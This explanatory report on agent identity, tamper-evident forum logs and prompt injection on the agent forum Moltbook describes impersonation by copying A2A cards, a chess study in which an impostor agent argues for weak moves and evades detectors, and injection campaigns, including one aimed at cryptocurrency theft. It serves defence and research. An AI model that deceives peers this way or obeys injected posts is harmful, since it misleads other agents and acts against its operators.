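A key identifies an agent but doesn't show who is responsible for it. Moltbook tries to show this through its ownership claim, which Meta seems to have valued. According to The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah described a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners" in a post that Axios obtained. A Meta spokesperson called it an "always-on directory", as The Next Web reported in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

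Shah's description fits few accounts, since only about 7% of registered agents had human verification in June 2026. Those agents are tied to an email address and an X account, neither of which proves a legal name. The claim also shows only who controlled the X account on the day it was made, and the agent may have changed hands since. The claim is still useful after a theft, because Moltbook's staff have someone to contact and the operator can use her X account to disown a false post.

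Ramil and colleagues propose a stronger link, in which the owner signs a credential that names the agent, what it may do, and when the permission starts and ends. The owner can't later deny having signed it. But she may use a pseudonym, and they acknowledge that the system can't force her to pay for damage beyond any money she has locked up in advance.

In August 2026, Benjamin and colleagues proposed tying the agent to the operator's face. Their system, BIND, encrypts the agent's ID together with the limits of its task, then applies an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a receiver can restore the message even if some bits are wrong. It converts a fresh image of the operator's face to a string of bits and combines this with the encoded message using exclusive-or, an operation that anyone can undo by applying the same bits again. The agent carries the result as a delegation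 token.

To use the token, the agent presents it to an identity provider, which applies the bits from its earlier record of the operator's face. Two images of the same person differ slightly, so some of the recovered bits are wrong, but the error-correcting code can repair them. If the record belongs to someone else, there are too many errors to repair and the provider recovers nothing useful. When the repair succeeds, a separate token service decrypts the agent's ID and task limits and gives the agent access. The two services' logs together link the agent's action to the person who approved it.

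In tests on a set of face photographs, the best version accepted 96% of genuine matches, so about one genuine attempt in 25 would fail. It accepted no false matches, but that result applies only to the faces in that set. The operator also has to be present to delegate each task, so Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks. On a forum, these would include claiming an agent or replacing a stolen key, but not posting.

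The main risk is theft of the stored face data. Everything else that goes into a token is either public or chosen by the person who makes it, so as the formulas stand, someone who stole the face records could probably make valid tokens in any enrolled person's name. An operator whose record is stolen can't replace her face the way she could replace a stolen key. The basic design stores the face records unencrypted, although Benjamin and colleagues say a provider could add protection.

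### Identity standards

Agents also need to recognise each other outside a single forum. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different developers find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, abilities and the web address where it accepts requests. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls this "shadowing".

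The A2A protocol uses signed cards to counter impersonation. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 introduced them in July 2025. Version 1.0, whose text became final around March 2026, specified exactly how to produce and check the signatures. The procedure resembles the one for signing a post. By August 2026, A2A's Python and JavaScript toolkits included functions for it.

Signing agent cards remains optional. Under the A2A specification, cards may carry signatures and clients should verify any that are present, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. An attacker can therefore remove a card's signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the removal.

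A card with a valid signature can also be false. The card can give the address of the key that verifies it, so an attacker can write a false card, sign it and point to their own key. Clients must therefore accept only keys they already have reason to trust. Ghumare notes that a signature shows that a card is intact but doesn't show whether its signer can be trusted. A2A has no standard registry to help clients decide whom to trust, so each organisation has to find or build its own list.

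A February 2026 Internet-Draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposes adding proof that whoever presents a card holds the matching private key. This would stop an agent from presenting a copied card as its own. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no standing as a standard.

The IETF is developing web bot authentication, in which an automated visitor signs its requests to a website and the site checks the signatures against a public key that the bot's operator has published. It set up a working group in 2025, and the group's main documents were still drafts in early 2026. The method could help a forum recognise traffic from a known company, but it would not necessarily distinguish between the company's agents.

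In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and asked for comments. Neither body then had a finished standard for a forum to adopt, so developers should look for later versions before relying on either effort.

### Can agents detect impostors themselves?

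Identity checks can't catch someone using a stolen key, or an agent that uses its own valid key to mislead others. Other agents might notice the deception from what the account writes. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this idea with chess, where a computer can measure how much damage each bad decision does.

Four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against the engine Stockfish, set to the level of a strong amateur. Each agent analysed one possible move, then the four discussed the options and voted. In some games, one of the four was an impostor that argued for weak moves, using strategies that an automated search had refined to cause damage and avoid detection. The researchers also trained a small language model as a detector, which read the discussion without taking part and estimated how likely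 each agent was to be the impostor.

The table gives the median advantage at the end of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. A single agent playing alone scored 0.

| Condition | No impostor | Strongest impostor |
|---|---|---|
| No warning or detector | +198 | −284.5 |
| Agents receive a warning that an impostor may be present | +46.5 | +145 |
| Agents see the detector's estimates before voting | +93 | +30.5 |
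| Agents receive both the warning and the estimates | +33 | +31.5 |
| Detector silently expels suspects | Not reported | +262 |

The warning helped a great deal when there was an impostor and did considerable harm when there wasn't. Agents treated a possible impostor as a certain one and accused each other, and a few accused themselves. The agents also produced 57% more reasoning text. If we treat the medians as rough averages, the warning helps on balance only when an impostor is present in more than about a quarter of games. Telling every agent to look for impostors would probably do more harm than good on a forum where most discussions are honest.

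Gemini, the model the agents ran on, also missed 61% of impostors when the researchers asked it to identify them from complete discussions. It tended to classify an agent as genuine if it sounded sincere and argued for a plausible move, as good impostors do.

Giving agents the detector's estimates created other problems. Some agents took a low probability of deception as evidence that a teammate was good at chess. In games without an impostor or a warning, agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after seeing the estimates, compared with 31% without them.

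Silent expulsion worked best. The detector flagged the strongest impostors in only 34% of their turns, but one flag was enough to expel them. It expelled the impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average. The comparison somewhat favors this method because the impostor remained the same agent throughout these games, while in the other impostor conditions the role moved to a random agent each turn. A forum would also have to deal with expelled impostors who returned under new names.

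Detectors need regular updating. One simple detector, based on word patterns, scored 0.99 out of 1 on early impostor strategies but 0.02 on later ones that had evolved to evade it. The researchers' own detector could adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples, which improved its results on 43 of 62 strategies. A platform would need staff to find and confirm such examples.

These results come from one model and one game, and a forum has no chess engine to identify harmful contributions. The case for keeping detection separate from the agents' discussion is still fairly strong, because an impostor in the discussion can read every accusation and learn from it. Automatic expulsion is riskier, because the detector removed one of the 60 honest players across 20 games. At that rate, a forum with 10,000 honest agents would expel more than 160 of them, so a person should review the evidence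 before a ban becomes permanent.

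## Detecting altered and deleted posts

When the Wiz researcher rewrote a live Moltbook post through the exposed database, readers had no way to tell that the text was new. A platform can make such changes detectable, but no single method covers all of them. There are six problems to detect:

- Someone edits a post, for example to recommend an unsafe version of a software package.
- Someone deletes a post, such as a warning about that version.
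- A post carries a false date. An agent could backdate a prediction so that it seems to have come true.
- Posts appear in a changed order, so that "I agree" seems to answer a different proposal.
- Someone adds, removes or reverses votes.
- The platform, or an intruder who controls it, shows different versions to different readers. This is called a split view.

### Audit records inside the database

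The easiest safeguard to add is an audit table. A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever data changes, saves the time, the login, the old text and the new text to this table. The table would have recorded Wiz's edit, because triggers run whether a change comes through the forum's own API or directly from a browser. Staff can also use the saved text to restore the original post.

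An intruder with administrator rights can switch off the trigger or rewrite the audit table. The platform can make this harder by immediately copying each record to a separate machine that accepts only new entries. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers still have to trust the operator if the log stays under the operator's control. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes the same objection to agents that log their own activity, since a compromised agent can omit or invent entries.

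Audit records are worth having anyway, because they help staff investigate.

### What signatures miss

Signatures on individual posts let readers detect edits but not deletions. Suppose the agent patchwatch recommends version 2.4 of a package on Monday, warns on Tuesday that 2.4 has a security hole, and writes about something else on Wednesday. An intruder then deletes Tuesday's post. Each signature covers only its own post, so the other two signatures are still valid, and a reader sees an authentic recommendation of 2.4 without the warning.

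In Nostr, an open protocol for social networks, users sign messages, called events, and send them to servers called relays. According to *NIP-01*, the protocol's basic specification, an event's ID is the hash of its contents, including the author's public key and the creation time. A relay can't alter an event without detection, but readers see no error if it leaves one out. They can find the missing event by requesting the same author's events from several relays and comparing the results, as long as one of those relays kept it.

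Replies can also suggest that a post was deleted. A Nostr reply normally includes the ID of the event it answers, so replies to a deleted post still refer to an event the reader can't find. This method can't detect the deletion of a post that nobody answered.

Including a number in each signed post would also help readers detect deletions. If patchwatch signs posts numbered 41, 42 and 43, a reader who finds only 41 and 43 knows that 42 is missing. However, the reader would not notice the removal of 43, the newest post, and a gap might only mean that a submission failed.

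Signatures don't establish dates either, because the author of a Nostr event sets its creation time.

Votes need their own signatures. Nostr records each upvote as a separate signed event that identifies the post, so a reader can count the votes instead of trusting a total. An intruder can hide votes but can't forge them in another agent's name. The drawback is that everyone can see how each agent voted.

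### Chaining posts with hashes

In a hash chain, each post includes the hash of the post before it. If patchwatch had chained its posts, Wednesday's post would contain the hash of Tuesday's, and the deletion would break that link, as would any edit to Tuesday's post. Swapping two posts would also break the chain, since a post can only contain the hash of something that already existed.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) analyses a chain in which each party signs its record together with the hash of the previous one. Removing a middle record, moving one elsewhere or changing an earlier one breaks the chain, as long as the signing keys stay secret. Checking the chain takes one hash and one signature per link. According to the paper, a link gives no evidence that the earlier author approved of the later record, because anyone can link to a public record.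 This is harmless for ordinary replies, but it matters if an agent claims to be acting on another agent's behalf.

Signatures are important because an intruder can repair an unsigned chain. After editing a post, she can make the chain consistent again by recalculating the hash in each later post, and only someone who saved an old hash elsewhere would notice. Even in a signed chain, she can remove the newest posts without breaking any links.

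Chains are also slow to check. To show that an old post belongs to a chain of a million posts, the platform might have to supply every link from that post to the latest one.

### A Merkle tree with four posts

A Merkle tree makes the check much faster. The platform hashes each post, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every post in the tree.

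In an example thread of four posts, post 1 asks which version of a package is safe, post 2 answers "2.4", post 3 agrees, and post 4 thanks them both. An intruder changes post 2 to "2.1", which has a known vulnerability. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. Real ones are usually 32 bytes long.

| Hash | Computed from | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
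| A | Post 1 | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| B | Post 2 | 9c47 | **e05d** |
| C | Post 3 | 71b8 | 71b8 |
| D | Post 4 | 0ad2 | 0ad2 |
| E | A and B | c6e9 | **185f** |
| F | C and D | 5b30 | 5b30 |
| Root | E and F | d274 | **8ab1** |

The edit changes B, which changes E, which changes the root. A reader who saved the root d274 can therefore detect the edit without having saved any of the posts.

She can check post 2 without the other posts. The platform sends her the text of post 2 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes A and F. Her software hashes the text to get B, combines A and B to get E, and combines E and F to get the root. The original text produces d274, while the altered text produces a different root. The intruder has no practical way to find false values of A and F that would make the altered text produce d274.

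Proofs stay small even for large forums, because each additional hash doubles the number of posts a proof can cover. Twenty hashes are enough for 1,048,576 posts. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes, less than many posts. A proof for any one of Moltbook's roughly 24 million posts and comments would need at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Storing the whole tree takes about two hashes per entry, or roughly 1.5 gigabytes for Moltbook.

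An inclusion proof shows that a given post is in the tree, but not that the reader has received every post in the thread. To find a deletion, someone has to compare the full list of entries with what the site displays.

### Bluesky's signed repositories

The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which keeps each account's public posts and other records in a repository built as a variant of the Merkle tree. Creating, changing or deleting a record changes the tree's root, and the new root is signed with the account's signing key in what the protocol calls a commit.

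Signing the repository's root protects the current contents well, but it leaves very little history. atproto's *Repository* specification says that deletion leaves no trace or "tombstone". A commit has a field for linking to the previous commit, which could have formed a hash chain, but the field is almost always empty. If an account deletes a post and signs the new root, someone who checks the repository the next day will find it valid, with no sign that a post is missing.

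Someone who was already following the account has better evidence. The protocol broadcasts each update with a list of the records that changed. The recipient's software applies the list in reverse and checks that the result matches the previous root. If the list omits a deletion, the roots don't match. The repository keeps no record of what disappeared and when, but anyone who keeps the broadcasts has one.

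An agent forum also couldn't rely on the timestamps that record names often contain, because the specification warns that they may be wrong. A commit doesn't state which public key verifies it, so old signatures can become ambiguous after an account changes its key. To avoid this, patchwatch includes the key's name in what it signs.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added, designed so that outsiders can detect removals and changes. The log's operator organizes the entries in a Merkle tree and, at regular intervals, publishes a signed statement of the tree's root and the number of entries, usually called a checkpoint.

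The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website. A careless or hacked certificate authority could issue a certificate for a site to somebody who doesn't own it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs where site owners can look for certificates they did not request. The logs make a bad certificate hard to hide, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. According to the specification, the method could work for any kind of data, which would include forum posts.

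When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. The holder can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log's operator can't provide one, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

A reader also needs to check that the log has only grown. She can do this with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects an old root to a new one. Suppose three more posts join the four-post thread. The old root d274 becomes the left half of the new tree, so the proof needs only the hash that covers posts 5 to 7. The reader combines the two and checks that she gets the new root. If the intruder had edited post 2 in the meantime, no such hash could connect d274 to the new root. A proof can be longer when the old tree was not complete. For example, going from three posts to seven takes four hashes. But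 even for 1,048,576 entries, the maximum is 21.

Certificate Transparency has shown that such logs can handle far more entries than today's agent forums produce. One log run by the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt had a final size of 144,660,325 entries in May 2026. An inclusion proof for any of them contains at most 28 hashes.

A forum that adopted this design would log each post when it arrived. It would record an honest edit as a new entry that identifies the version it replaces, so readers could tell the edit apart from tampering. Independent monitors would download the entries and compare them with the live site.

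### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest log operator can still keep two logs, one with the safe version of post 2 and one with the dangerous version. Each log grows correctly and all its proofs are valid, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell that anything is wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that, unless another mechanism closes it, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

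Readers can close the gap by comparing the roots they have received. A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, describes several ways to do this, including "gossip", in which users pass checkpoints to each other. Gossip works only if people who saw different versions happen to be in contact.

Witnesses make the comparison more systematic. A witness is an outside party that stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. It signs a new checkpoint only if the log provides a valid consistency proof. According to *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, the signature means that the checkpoint was the largest consistent version the witness had seen at the stated time. Readers accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed.

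The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are 15 witnesses and readers require eight signatures, any two groups of eight share at least one witness. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so the operator can't get both approved unless the shared witness cheats. If as many as three witnesses might be dishonest, readers should require ten signatures, because any two groups of ten share at least five witnesses, at least two of them honest. All readers and monitors need to use the same list of witnesses, because if two groups of readers trusted entirely separate witnesses, the operator could show each group a different log.

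transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses check only how the log grows, and that other parties have to judge its contents. A log can therefore have valid signatures even if its posts are false.

The same article describes 15 small hardware devices, ArmoredWitnesses, that volunteers around the world look after. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they are less independent than 15 witnesses from separate organizations would be. Witness services for general use were still at an early stage in 2026. In April, transparency.dev listed test services run by TrustFabric and said the production version was in preparation. In June, another operator, IPng, was running testing and staging witnesses and building a production witness. A forum could instead recruit its own witnesses, perhaps universities or competing platforms.

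Speed is a harder problem for a forum than for website certificates. Both operators' staging witnesses accept a list of logs whose name suggests it is meant for ten requests a second across 4,000 logs. If the logs shared that capacity evenly, each could have a new checkpoint about every seven minutes. First comments on Moltbook often arrive within a minute, so many agents would read and answer a post before any witness had signed a root that covered it. Until then, the author's signature and the log's receipt have to protect the post.

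Some systems publish the root on a public blockchain instead, so that everyone sees the same one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, does this in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. Using a blockchain replaces trust in particular witnesses with trust in the blockchain, and it doesn't necessarily make the root available sooner.

### Which safeguard detects which change

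The table assumes that the platform treats votes as signed records, like posts. For chains and trees, it also assumes that the reader saved an earlier hash or root somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

| Safeguard | Edited post | Deleted post | False date | Changed order | Altered votes | Split view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records | Staff only | Staff only | Staff only | Staff only | Staff only | No |
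| Signed posts | Yes | No | No | No | Forged votes, but not missing ones | No |
| Hash chain | Yes | Yes, except posts added since the saved hash | Only if it contradicts the order | Yes | As for posts | No |
| Merkle tree | Yes | Yes, except posts added since the saved root | Only if it contradicts a saved root | Yes | As for posts | No |
| Transparency log | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is well before the logging time | Yes | As for posts | Only if readers compare roots |
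| Log with witnesses | Yes | Yes | Same, but with an outside clock | Yes | As for posts | Yes, if enough witnesses are honest |

False dates are the hardest to rule out. A witnessed checkpoint from Thursday proves that the posts it covers existed by Thursday, but it doesn't show whether a post dated Monday was written that day and submitted late, or written on Wednesday and backdated. Authors can establish the earliest time a post could have been signed by quoting a recent checkpoint's root in the signed text. Nobody could have known the root beforehand, so the author must have signed the post after that checkpoint appeared.

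None of these methods shows that a post is true. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, signing a record of its agents' actions commits a participant to the record's accuracy, but does not show that the actions took place.

### Posts withheld before the log records them

A log can't reveal a post that never reached it. Suppose patchwatch submits its warning and the forum's server discards it before sending anything to the log. The tree is still correct, the witnesses sign the next checkpoint, and every proof works. *Agent Flight Recorder* protects the events it has recorded, but it explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

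The platform could reduce the risk by returning a signed receipt for each post, as Certificate Transparency logs do for certificates. The author's software could then check at the next heartbeat that the post is in the log. If it isn't, the author can show the receipt to others. Authors would need to automate the check, since so few return to their own threads.

If the platform refuses to give a receipt, the author knows something is wrong but can't prove it to anyone else, since a refusal looks the same as a network failure. She can send the post directly to a log that another organisation runs. Signed numbering also helps, because the number on patchwatch's next post will reveal the gap even though the log never received the missing post.

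Figuera proposes a related scheme, Sello, for cases where the agent itself might hide something. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt of what it saw, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner can then find out what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. But the scheme covers only services that take part, and a service working with a dishonest agent could fail to issue a receipt.

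### Deleting posts lawfully

Forums sometimes have to delete posts, for example when an agent publishes its operator's home address or a court orders a removal. A log that kept every post's text forever would make this impossible, so it should keep only hashes and leave the text in an ordinary database.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a prototype that computes each entry in its tree from the hash of a message, not directly from the message. An auditor who has the hashes can therefore rebuild the tree and check the root after the text is gone.

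The forum would also add a signed deletion notice to the log, identifying the deleted post, the date, who ordered the removal and the general reason. Monitors could then flag for investigation any entry that has neither text nor a notice. Nostr's deletion requests are similar signed events that may give a reason. Bluesky's protocol instead leaves no trace of a deletion, which is better for privacy but makes an intruder's deletion hard to distinguish from the author's own.

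Keeping a hash has several limits.

A hash can reveal short or predictable text. Someone who suspects that a deleted post contained a certain phone number can hash that number, or every possible number, and look for a match. The forum should combine each post with a long random value before hashing it, and destroy that value when it deletes the text. Readers need the random value to check a post before it is deleted, so anyone who saved both the value and the text can prove afterward what the post said.

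The rest of the log entry may also be sensitive, because even without the post's text it can show which agent posted, when, and that a moderator removed the post. Under European data protection law, a hash may count as personal data if someone can link it to a person. A platform should get legal advice before it promises to keep anything permanently.

Deleting a post also doesn't remove other people's copies. *On deleting and editing notes*, from nos.social, says its Nostr app offers deletion even though not all relays will honour it. On an agent forum, the text may also survive in the memory files of every agent that read it.

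Finally, a deletion notice can give a false reason. An intruder with staff powers could remove a true warning and record the reason as "privacy". The log would still record the removal and whose key authorised it, which would give investigators a starting point. It would help to require the author's signature for any deletion recorded as the author's request, and a moderator's signature for every other deletion.

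### Content credentials for text

Logs and repositories protect posts on the platform where they appeared. When an agent copies a post into an email or another forum, that evidence usually doesn't go with it. Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed, and they are meant to stay with the content. They are best known from photos and videos, but the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the standard, added support for plain text documents in version 2.3 (January 2026).

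Plain text has no separate place for such a record, so the method adds it to the end of the text as a run of invisible Unicode characters, one for each byte. To check a post, software removes these characters and converts the visible text to a standard form, so that equivalent encodings of an accented letter give the same hash. It then compares the text's hash with the one in the signed record. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a library for this method, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other way of embedding the record is feasible.

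Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for these characters, but they accept that it is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text.

Many programs strip the invisible characters that hold a post's credential, and an agent forum has a good reason to do so, because attackers can hide instructions in such characters. A post that loses its credential looks the same as one that never had one. The characters also take up nearly four bytes for every byte of the credential. If an agent copies a post and its hidden credential into its own signed post, the new post has two credentials, which the validator in Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* reports as a fault.

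Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard also defines methods for structured text, such as source code, and for web pages. The web page method allows only one record per page, so it doesn't suit a thread with posts by many agents. A forum would do better to store each credential separately and offer it through the API. C2PA's implementation guidance allows this for formats such as text. The guidance also covers trusted timestamps, in which an outside service confirms that the content existed at a certain time. In any form, a content credential can reveal an edit but not a deletion, because it disappears with the post.

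### What agent platforms use in late 2026

At least one agent forum was built on signed posts. In *Clawstr*, Gleason announces a Moltbook alternative that runs on Nostr. Each agent creates its own key pair and signs its posts, replies and votes as Nostr events, so an intruder at a relay can't rewrite them unnoticed. The announcement presents this as a cure for the problems of a central database, which is fair with regard to editing. However, a relay can still leave posts out, and the announcement mentions no transparency log or witnesses. It is unclear how much agents still use Clawstr. The developers of a smaller open-source forum say they also use signed records, which they keep on personal data servers.

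Nothing public indicates that Moltbook signs posts or publishes a log of them. Its readers therefore depend on whatever internal records Moltbook's staff keep.

Agent messaging uses witnesses on a small scale. Tulpa's *Witness Service* documentation describes an outside log for INK, a protocol for messages between agents. Each agent keeps its own hash chain, but a dishonest agent could keep two and show a different one to each partner. The witness records hashes and basic details of each event, without the message text, so that a mismatch between the two chains can be detected. Agents that rely on a single witness still have to trust it.

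Most other work consists of proposals and prototypes. *Agent Flight Recorder*, from September 2026, describes itself as the first evaluated system to combine tamper-evident agent records, selective disclosure and blockchain publication. *Right to History* (2026) applies a transparency log to the actions an agent takes on a computer. The prototype for messages between organisations gives its log and its witness separate signing keys, but the witness is independent only if a different party holds the witness's key. *Clawdentity* (Vemula, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, specifies signed requests between agents.

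No agent forum is publicly known to combine signed posts with a witnessed log. Both techniques already exist, and at Moltbook's size the storage would cost very little. The harder work is probably finding independent witnesses and getting agents' software to run the checks. An agent that reads the feed without these checks is as easy to mislead as before.

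## Limiting the harm from injected posts

Signatures and logs can show that nobody has changed a post, but the original may have been an attack. Anyone who can register an agent can publish a prompt injection that will pass every integrity check. The defender then has to stop agents that read the post from following the injected instructions.

### From post to action

Suppose an attacker wants other people's agents to send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. Four things have to happen.

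1. The post has to appear among those that agents request. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the work of a security company's research team, Moltbook's heartbeat file gave requests for the 15 newest posts and for the ten at the top of the "Hot" ranking.

2. An agent has to read it. During the heartbeat, the agent's software downloads the posts and adds their text to the model's context, next to the operator's instructions.

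3. The model has to treat the post as an instruction to follow, not just as something to read.

4. A tool has to carry it out. A language model only produces text, and OpenClaw turns some of that text into commands, emails or payments. If the agent has no access to a wallet, the attack fails here, whatever the model decided.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempted attack on Moltbook in which an account posted an emotional story about an abusive owner and claimed to reveal the owner's private key in revenge. The account's other posts contained fake instruction tags and directions for building a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and posted warnings. Nobody has verified whether any agent sent money.

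How the agent's software labels the text partly determines whether the third step succeeds. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran 169 injection attacks against an OpenClaw agent on a real server, with working email, chat and wallet accounts they controlled. The attacks' goals included stealing files, switching off the firewall and sending money. The share of attacks that achieved their goal ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

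Attacks through group chats succeeded every time with all five models, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw's code, which gave group messages the same "user" role as the operator's own messages but gave text from tools a separate role.

Agents normally receive Moltbook posts through a tool, so the closest match in these tests is a tutorial that the agent fetched from a public web page. Those attacks never succeeded against four of the models and succeeded 20% of the time against Gemini. The same techniques worked better in a file on the agent's own machine, succeeding up to 50% of the time. An agent that saves a post and rereads it later may therefore be at greater risk than one that reads it once. However, the test file was a to-do list, which an agent is more likely to act on than saved notes.

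### What database access adds

An attacker with an ordinary account may have trouble even getting agents to see a malicious post. When Zenity Labs studied Moltbook in early 2026, cryptocurrency spam could push a new post out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. An agent that checked the newest posts every 30 minutes had about a one in 30 chance of seeing a post that stayed there for a minute. Some posts stayed in the Hot ranking for more than 17 days, and Zenity estimated that a new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach its top ten.

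Someone who can write to the database can skip all this by editing a post already in the top ten. The edited post keeps its author's name, votes and replies. An agent that checked the Hot ranking every four hours would read the post about 100 times in 17 days.

If the platform scans posts for injections only when agents submit them, it misses any injection added later by editing the database directly. The platform therefore has to scan each post again when sending it to readers, or the reader's own software has to scan it.

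### The Zenity campaign

Zenity Labs tested how many agents it could influence through posts alone. To avoid doing harm, it used links to its own website, which recorded each visitor's IP address.

The team's first post, written by hand in the style of a prompt injection, drew five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. When the team posted the same text again, Moltbook suspended the account. A reworded version drew no votes or comments.

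The team then tested posts on its own agents. It saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one post with a test version, and had the agents read the altered list during their heartbeats. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus models, mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded much better to stories about an investigation, to open questions, and to posts about heartbeats and skills, subjects that already appear in an agent's instructions.

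For the live campaign, the team automatically generated varied posts about a supposed network for coordinating agents, then published and upvoted them from several accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team. In less than a week, the website logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

The log shows only that some machine requested the URL, but Zenity interprets each visit as an agent that read a post and decided to follow its link. A search engine's crawler or a person browsing Moltbook could also have made the request, and Zenity does not describe how it ruled these out. IP addresses are also an imperfect count of agents, because several agents can share one address and a single agent's address can change during a week. Zenity refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion, which is probably a safer estimate than 1,000.

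The campaign is good evidence that strangers' posts can lead many agents to contact an outside server. This matters because the linked page can contain further instructions that Moltbook cannot scan. But even if every visitor was an agent, the visits do not show that the same agents would have revealed a key or run a dangerous command. Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, and many operators would have allowed it.

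A stronger test would ask readers to do something they have no ordinary reason to do. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test on Moltbook in *Agents in the Wild*. An anonymous agent hid an instruction in a post's formatting code, asking readers to reply with a particular word and their username. Such replies would be better evidence that agents follow hidden instructions, but they would not show that an agent would do something harmful.

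### How common hostile posts are

Estimates of hostile content on Moltbook range from nearly one post in five to about one prompt injection for every 800 posts and comments. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

The highest figure comes from *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), which used a language model to sort 228,684 posts into benign and harmful, then divide the harmful ones into three categories. *Agents in the Wild* instead searched posts and comments for text patterns associated with attacks. Tran cites a third assessment, which covered Moltbook's first 72 hours.

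| Source | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | All harmful posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | The same posts | Malicious posts only | 1.48% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 483,065 posts and comments | Matches for any attack pattern | 15,915, or about one per 30 items |
| *Agents in the Wild* | The same items | Matches for prompt injection | About 590, or one per 800 items |
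| Assessment cited by Tran | First 72 hours | Prompt injection attacks | 506, mostly from one actor |

Most of the posts that 10a Labs counted as harmful contained no technical attack. It classified 12.88% of all posts as manipulative, a category that included flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and another 3.7% as toxic, meaning insults and harassment. When specialists reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model's labels most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. Two spam campaigns on a single day produced 7,179 posts, probably about a sixth of the harmful total.

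The malicious category is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed its posts. However, it also covers scams and misinformation, so it isn't a count of prompt injections. Its two largest groups of posts were a trading scam and predictions of civilisation's collapse, each posted by only two accounts.

*Agents in the Wild* used pattern matching to find attacks. "API injection", which apparently means text with API calls for other agents to run, made up 61.5% of the matches. Social engineering made up 31.9%. It means persuading an agent, for example with a philosophical post that urges agents to free themselves from human control. Only 3.7% of the matches were prompt injection. Pattern matching can't reliably distinguish an attack from a tutorial or a warning that quotes one. The categories are also loosely defined. The study's example of prompt injection is a post with code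 for exploiting a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, which is mainly an attack on the platform.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that social engineering was the most effective kind of attack, partly because attack posts had six times the average score of other posts. The scores are weak evidence, because the four highest-scoring posts account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. Three of them scored over 700,000 in a data set of 27,269 agents, so most of those votes were probably automated. A high score also doesn't mean that agents obeyed the post. Among the replies to attacks, 7.5% warned against or reported them, 4.9% complied, and 17% treated them as a topic for philosophical discussion. Even an agent that agreed to do something in a reply may not have done it.

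All these figures measure exposure, meaning the hostile text that agents might have read. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromise, in which an agent acts on such text against its operator's wishes. Measuring compromise would require both the platform's logs, which can show which agents downloaded a post, and records from the operators' machines, which alone can show what the agents did next. Nobody has published such a measurement for Moltbook.

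### When a genuine peer asks for too much

An agent can confirm that a message comes from a known peer and still be wrong to do what the peer asks. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested this in a simulation where agents prepared short briefings about a fictional event or a stock of supplies. In a typical case, the user had authorised a draft but not its publication, and a hostile peer asked the coordinating agent to publish it.

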